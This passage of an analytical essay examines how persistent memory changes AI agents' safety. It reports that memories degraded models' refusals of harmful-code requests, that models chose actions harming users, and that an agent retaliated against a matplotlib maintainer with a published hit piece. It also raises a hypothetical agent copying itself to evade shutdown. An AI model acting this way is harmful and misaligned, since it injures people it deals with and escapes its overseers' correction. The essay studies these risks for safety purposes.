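| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 1.6 |

The first split takes ten bookings on average, and the next four take about twelve in total. A tester who tried five bookings at launch would probably find no splits. Without the notes file, the chance of a split would stay at 10% per booking however long the agent ran.

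Chance can also make copies of this agent differ in how safe they are. One copy might split its first booking, while another has a 12% chance of reaching 20 bookings without a split. These two copies would have the same weights and scaffold and differ only in their stored state, yet Perrier and Bennett call such agents stateless despite their external memory.

Notes can also preserve a mistake. If the booking agent saves its unchecked sentence about the traveller's railcard, the error will carry over into later sessions, which may not contain the conversation that would reveal it.

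### What a writable store adds in principle

The best formal argument that an agent differs in kind from its model concerns what each can compute. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) starts from a model that always gives the same output for the same input and can read only a limited amount of text. Such a model is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states.

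To see why this is a limit, suppose the model has a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a window of $N$ tokens, and keeps continuing its own text. There are only $V^N$ ways to fill the window, and each determines the next token. After at most $V^N$ further steps, the model must have stopped or returned to an earlier window, after which it repeats itself forever. With 32,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, $V^N$ has more than 18,000 digits, so no real model would run long enough to reach it. A more practical limit is that the model loses anything that leaves the window.

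#### A universal computer from 29 cases

Schuurmans gave a fixed model a memory that it could read and write through a simple loop, and used the combination to simulate a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one position at a time, according to a fixed table. A universal one can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time. Schuurmans chose one with only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1.

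His memory is a list of named entries. One holds the next prompt, another the current position on the tape, and the rest include the tape's symbols. At each step, the software fetches the prompt, inserts into it the symbol from the current position, and calls the model. It then finds the assignments in the model's output, including the choice of the next prompt, and applies them to the memory.

For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it should leave the 0, move right and change to state B. If it reads a 1, it should leave the 1, move right and stay in state A. The prompt for state A expresses these rules as a conditional, and the model has to output the right set of assignments.

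The table requires only 29 prompts, because one of the 15 states ignores the symbol it reads. Schuurmans tried all 29 on Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B without changing its weights, and it gave the right output every time. Since every step of every computation is one of these cases, the model and memory together can carry out any computation that the universal machine can.

Schuurmans also limited the surrounding software to simple pattern matching, so that it wouldn't do the hard part. But the model's part was also small enough that a table with 29 rows could replace it. The universality comes from joining a limited controller to an unlimited store, and we can infer little from it about how intelligent the controller is. The model was also brittle in this role. He had to keep the prompts terse, and he could not get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do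 something else".

#### Using the output as the memory

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini later removed the separate memory. Their software gives the model a fixed set of instructions and the two symbols at the front of a long string. It adds the model's output to the end of the string, moves forward by one symbol and calls the model again. The model's output therefore becomes its input once the software has moved through the symbols ahead of it.

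They translated the same universal machine into 2,027 rules of this kind and found a single prompt with which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly. Sixteen of the rules produce two symbols instead of one. Without them, every step would add one symbol and pass over one, so the working string could never grow and the system could not carry out every computation.

So an agent doesn't need a notes file to be a universal computer. But this set-up differs from ordinary text generation, where the window contains the latest text. Most of the string lies outside the window, and something has to store it and feed it back in order. Schuurmans and colleagues treat this as a generalised way of generating text rather than as external memory. In terms of the five senses of "different in kind", however, it is still a loop around the network with storage the network lacks.

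A single call, or a loop with only a bounded window, can compute less than a loop with unlimited storage. Gato's loop had only a bounded window. A notes file and an ever-growing output allow the same computations in principle, but the number of calls they require can differ greatly. With a working string of 100 symbols, the 2024 construction needs 980,400 calls to move the simulated machine one position to the right, while the 2023 construction needs one call because it can go straight to a named entry.

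Real storage is finite, so a real agent is, strictly speaking, also a finite automaton. In practice, these results mean that a developer can let the same model handle larger jobs by giving it more storage, without retraining it.

This difference in computation does not imply a difference in agency. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that their method would also work with a table that predicts each word from the previous three, and hardly anybody would call such a table an agent. The results are also a reason not to expect a complete safety test. No general procedure can work out, for every starting memory, whether an idealised agent with unlimited storage will ever take a certain action, because such a procedure would also solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. Real agents have limited storage, but testers can still try only a tiny fraction of the notes an agent might write.

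### Safety after memory accumulates

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's changes to itself have unintended harmful results. To test memory, they ran the coding agent SE-Agent, with Qwen3-Coder-480B as its model, for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs. The agent condensed its attempts into general strategies. They then gave the model the RedCode-Gen benchmark's requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. They also tested the model with an added instruction to treat the memories as references and decide independently.

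| Condition | Refused | Attack succeeded | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| With its strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| With its strategies and the instruction | 66.9% | 13.1% | 20.0% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the two published rates. It shows that refusals fell much more than successful attacks rose. The instruction recovered a little over a quarter of the lost refusals.

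The strategies came from ordinary repair work, so the result resembles the earlier finding that training on harmless agent tasks can weaken refusals, except that here the weights never changed. The comparison can't show whether the agent's own experience caused the result, because a coding manual of the same length might also have made the model more likely to start writing code. A fairer test would include such a manual.

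The result can also be consistent with the finding that agents often fail to use condensed experience faithfully, because text can make a model more willing to write code even if the model doesn't follow the advice in it. Not every memory has a large effect, as Lee and colleagues found when they disabled one in a chemistry scaffold.

#### Learning the wrong lesson from good ratings

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues studied agents that copy whatever earned good feedback. They wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a set of past actions, the ratings those actions received and a new request. In one case, a medical agent whose memory showed high ratings for reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

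In more than 60% of cases with the memories, leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that harmed the interests of users or other people involved. Without the memories, none of the seven models did so. Instructing the models to treat memories only as references reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

The researchers wrote these memories themselves, so the figures show what misleading memories can do, not how often agents create them. They also simulated a customer-service agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, that accumulated its own memories over 100 rounds, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. The agent's safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings.

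A self-reinforcing note could produce this kind of sudden change, although ten requests are a small sample and this was one simulated run. By contrast, when Shao and colleagues had models train themselves on self-generated tasks, safety declined gradually. A developer who checked an agent's memory only once a month could miss a sudden change for weeks.

#### Whether clearing the memory helps

In the SE-Agent experiment, deleting the strategies would recreate the no-memory condition, because the weights are the same in both. The refusal rate should therefore return to about 99.4%. A test on a deployed agent would still be useful, because deleting one file might leave copies elsewhere.

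Changed weights are harder to repair than notes. After one model had trained itself, additional safety training raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. A developer could restore an older copy of the weights, but couldn't simply delete one bad lesson from the new ones, as they could delete a bad note if someone found it. Deleting all the notes is easier, but also removes whatever useful experience the agent has gained.

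Agents can store programs as well as notes. In 25 test cases, Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task that might lead them to write a tool, then a similar task that required more care. For instance, an agent might write a tool for unpacking archives and later use it on an archive designed to overwrite a file outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. The saved tool was faulty in 34.5% of the second tasks, and in another 31% the agent used a sound tool unsafely.

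These rates don't show that saving the tools caused the problem, since an agent might make the same mistake in fresh code. But a faulty saved program will still run incorrectly if the developer replaces the model with a safer one, whereas a note affects the agent only through the model's response to it.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents. The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In his first account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a person who understands the changes to be involved in any new code, so closing the agent's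 request was routine.

Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, adds that the request offered a minor speed improvement in response to an issue marked as suitable for beginners. When the request was closed, the agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that it had written about Shambaugh. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*, the post accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and the agent later apologised.

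*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts by Shambaugh on The Shamblog, analyzes the agent's public activity. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that it was acting autonomously. He acknowledges that someone could still have told it beforehand to retaliate. The other possibility he considers is that the agent started with harmless instructions and repeatedly edited its own goals.

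The operator later came forward anonymously. In the account that The Shamblog published, the operator describes a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They say they supervised the agent very little and sent it replies of five to ten words. A reply that short could still contain an order to retaliate. But if the account is accurate, several parts of the system probably contributed to the agent's behavior.

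#### The persona file

The agent's personality came from a file called SOUL.md, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* notes that the file was in plain English and used none of the usual jailbreaking techniques. The file's only real rule was a crude instruction not to be unpleasant.

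The file makes a combative reply less surprising, and Goldstein's side could point out that it gave anyone who read it some warning. But "don't back down" is also advice someone might give a shy colleague. Nobody could have predicted from that sentence alone that the agent would research a volunteer and publish an attack on his character.

#### The memory

It is hardest to establish what the agent's memory contributed. Shambaugh was right to ask for the history of SOUL.md. If the agent itself added the line about not backing down, this would be a real case of a self-written instruction leading to harm, but if the operator wrote it, the line is an ordinary prompt. One version of the file can't show who wrote each line, and a record of public activity can't show which notes the model received before it wrote the post.

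The agent also published some of its configuration on its blog. If it or another agent later fetched that page, the text could return to a context window even after the operator deleted the original files.

#### The loop and its permissions

A model in a chat window could have written the same attack, but a person would have had to publish it. The loop let the agent continue without a person's approval, and the agent's accounts let it submit code and publish posts. The operator ran it on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts, which protected the operator's data but did not protect Shambaugh. A rule in the scaffold that held every blog post until a person approved it would probably have prevented the harm, whatever the agent's notes contained.

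#### The model

A model responded to the rejection by writing a personal attack. Its training did not make it refuse, at least with this persona and history. It is hard to tell which model it was, because the operator switched between several from different companies.

A single incident isn't enough to separate these contributions, but someone with the complete logs could do it by replaying the rejection many times and changing one thing at a time. They could replace the persona file with OpenClaw's default, remove the agent's notes or change the model. If attacks appeared only with the edited persona, that would be good evidence that the file was necessary. If they appeared with several personas but only one model, the model's training probably contributed more.

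### Whether stopping the writes would switch an agent off

MJ Rathbun kept running for six days after the attack. In a later comment, the agent asked what an operator could do to correct it besides adding a note to its prompt. An operator could stop the program.

In the 2023 thread, one reply to Gwern suggested that, for the Smallville characters, shutting down could instead mean no longer adding information to the memory stream. Gwern objected that this would leave the context window untouched, and that an agent could still act on a memory that no longer changed, for example by writing a script that broke into other computers and installed copies of itself. He added that if the file on disk were read-only, a text file in the computer's working memory could serve the same purpose.

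Gwern was right about this. In Shao and colleagues' 40 cases, the memories were fixed before the test began, and the models still chose harmful actions. A Smallville character whose plan for the day was already in its memory stream could presumably keep following it. The booking agent could still spend money if its notes file were read-only.

Stopping the agent from writing to that file would limit further drift through it. In the ticket-splitting example, freezing the notes after the second entry would keep the chance of a split at 31%. Deleting them would return it to 10%, and only stopping the loop or blocking the purchases would bring it to zero. Even stopping the loop would not be enough if the agent had already started programs elsewhere. Gwern made the related point that a system that wants to be shut down might have no reason to care whether other AI systems it had created shut down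 too.

The proposal is more plausible as an account of identity. If a Smallville character remains the same character from day to day because of its growing list of memories, then freezing the list might end that character in some sense. But people who can no longer form new memories still act, and an agent whose memory is frozen can still do harm if it has access to a working credit card.
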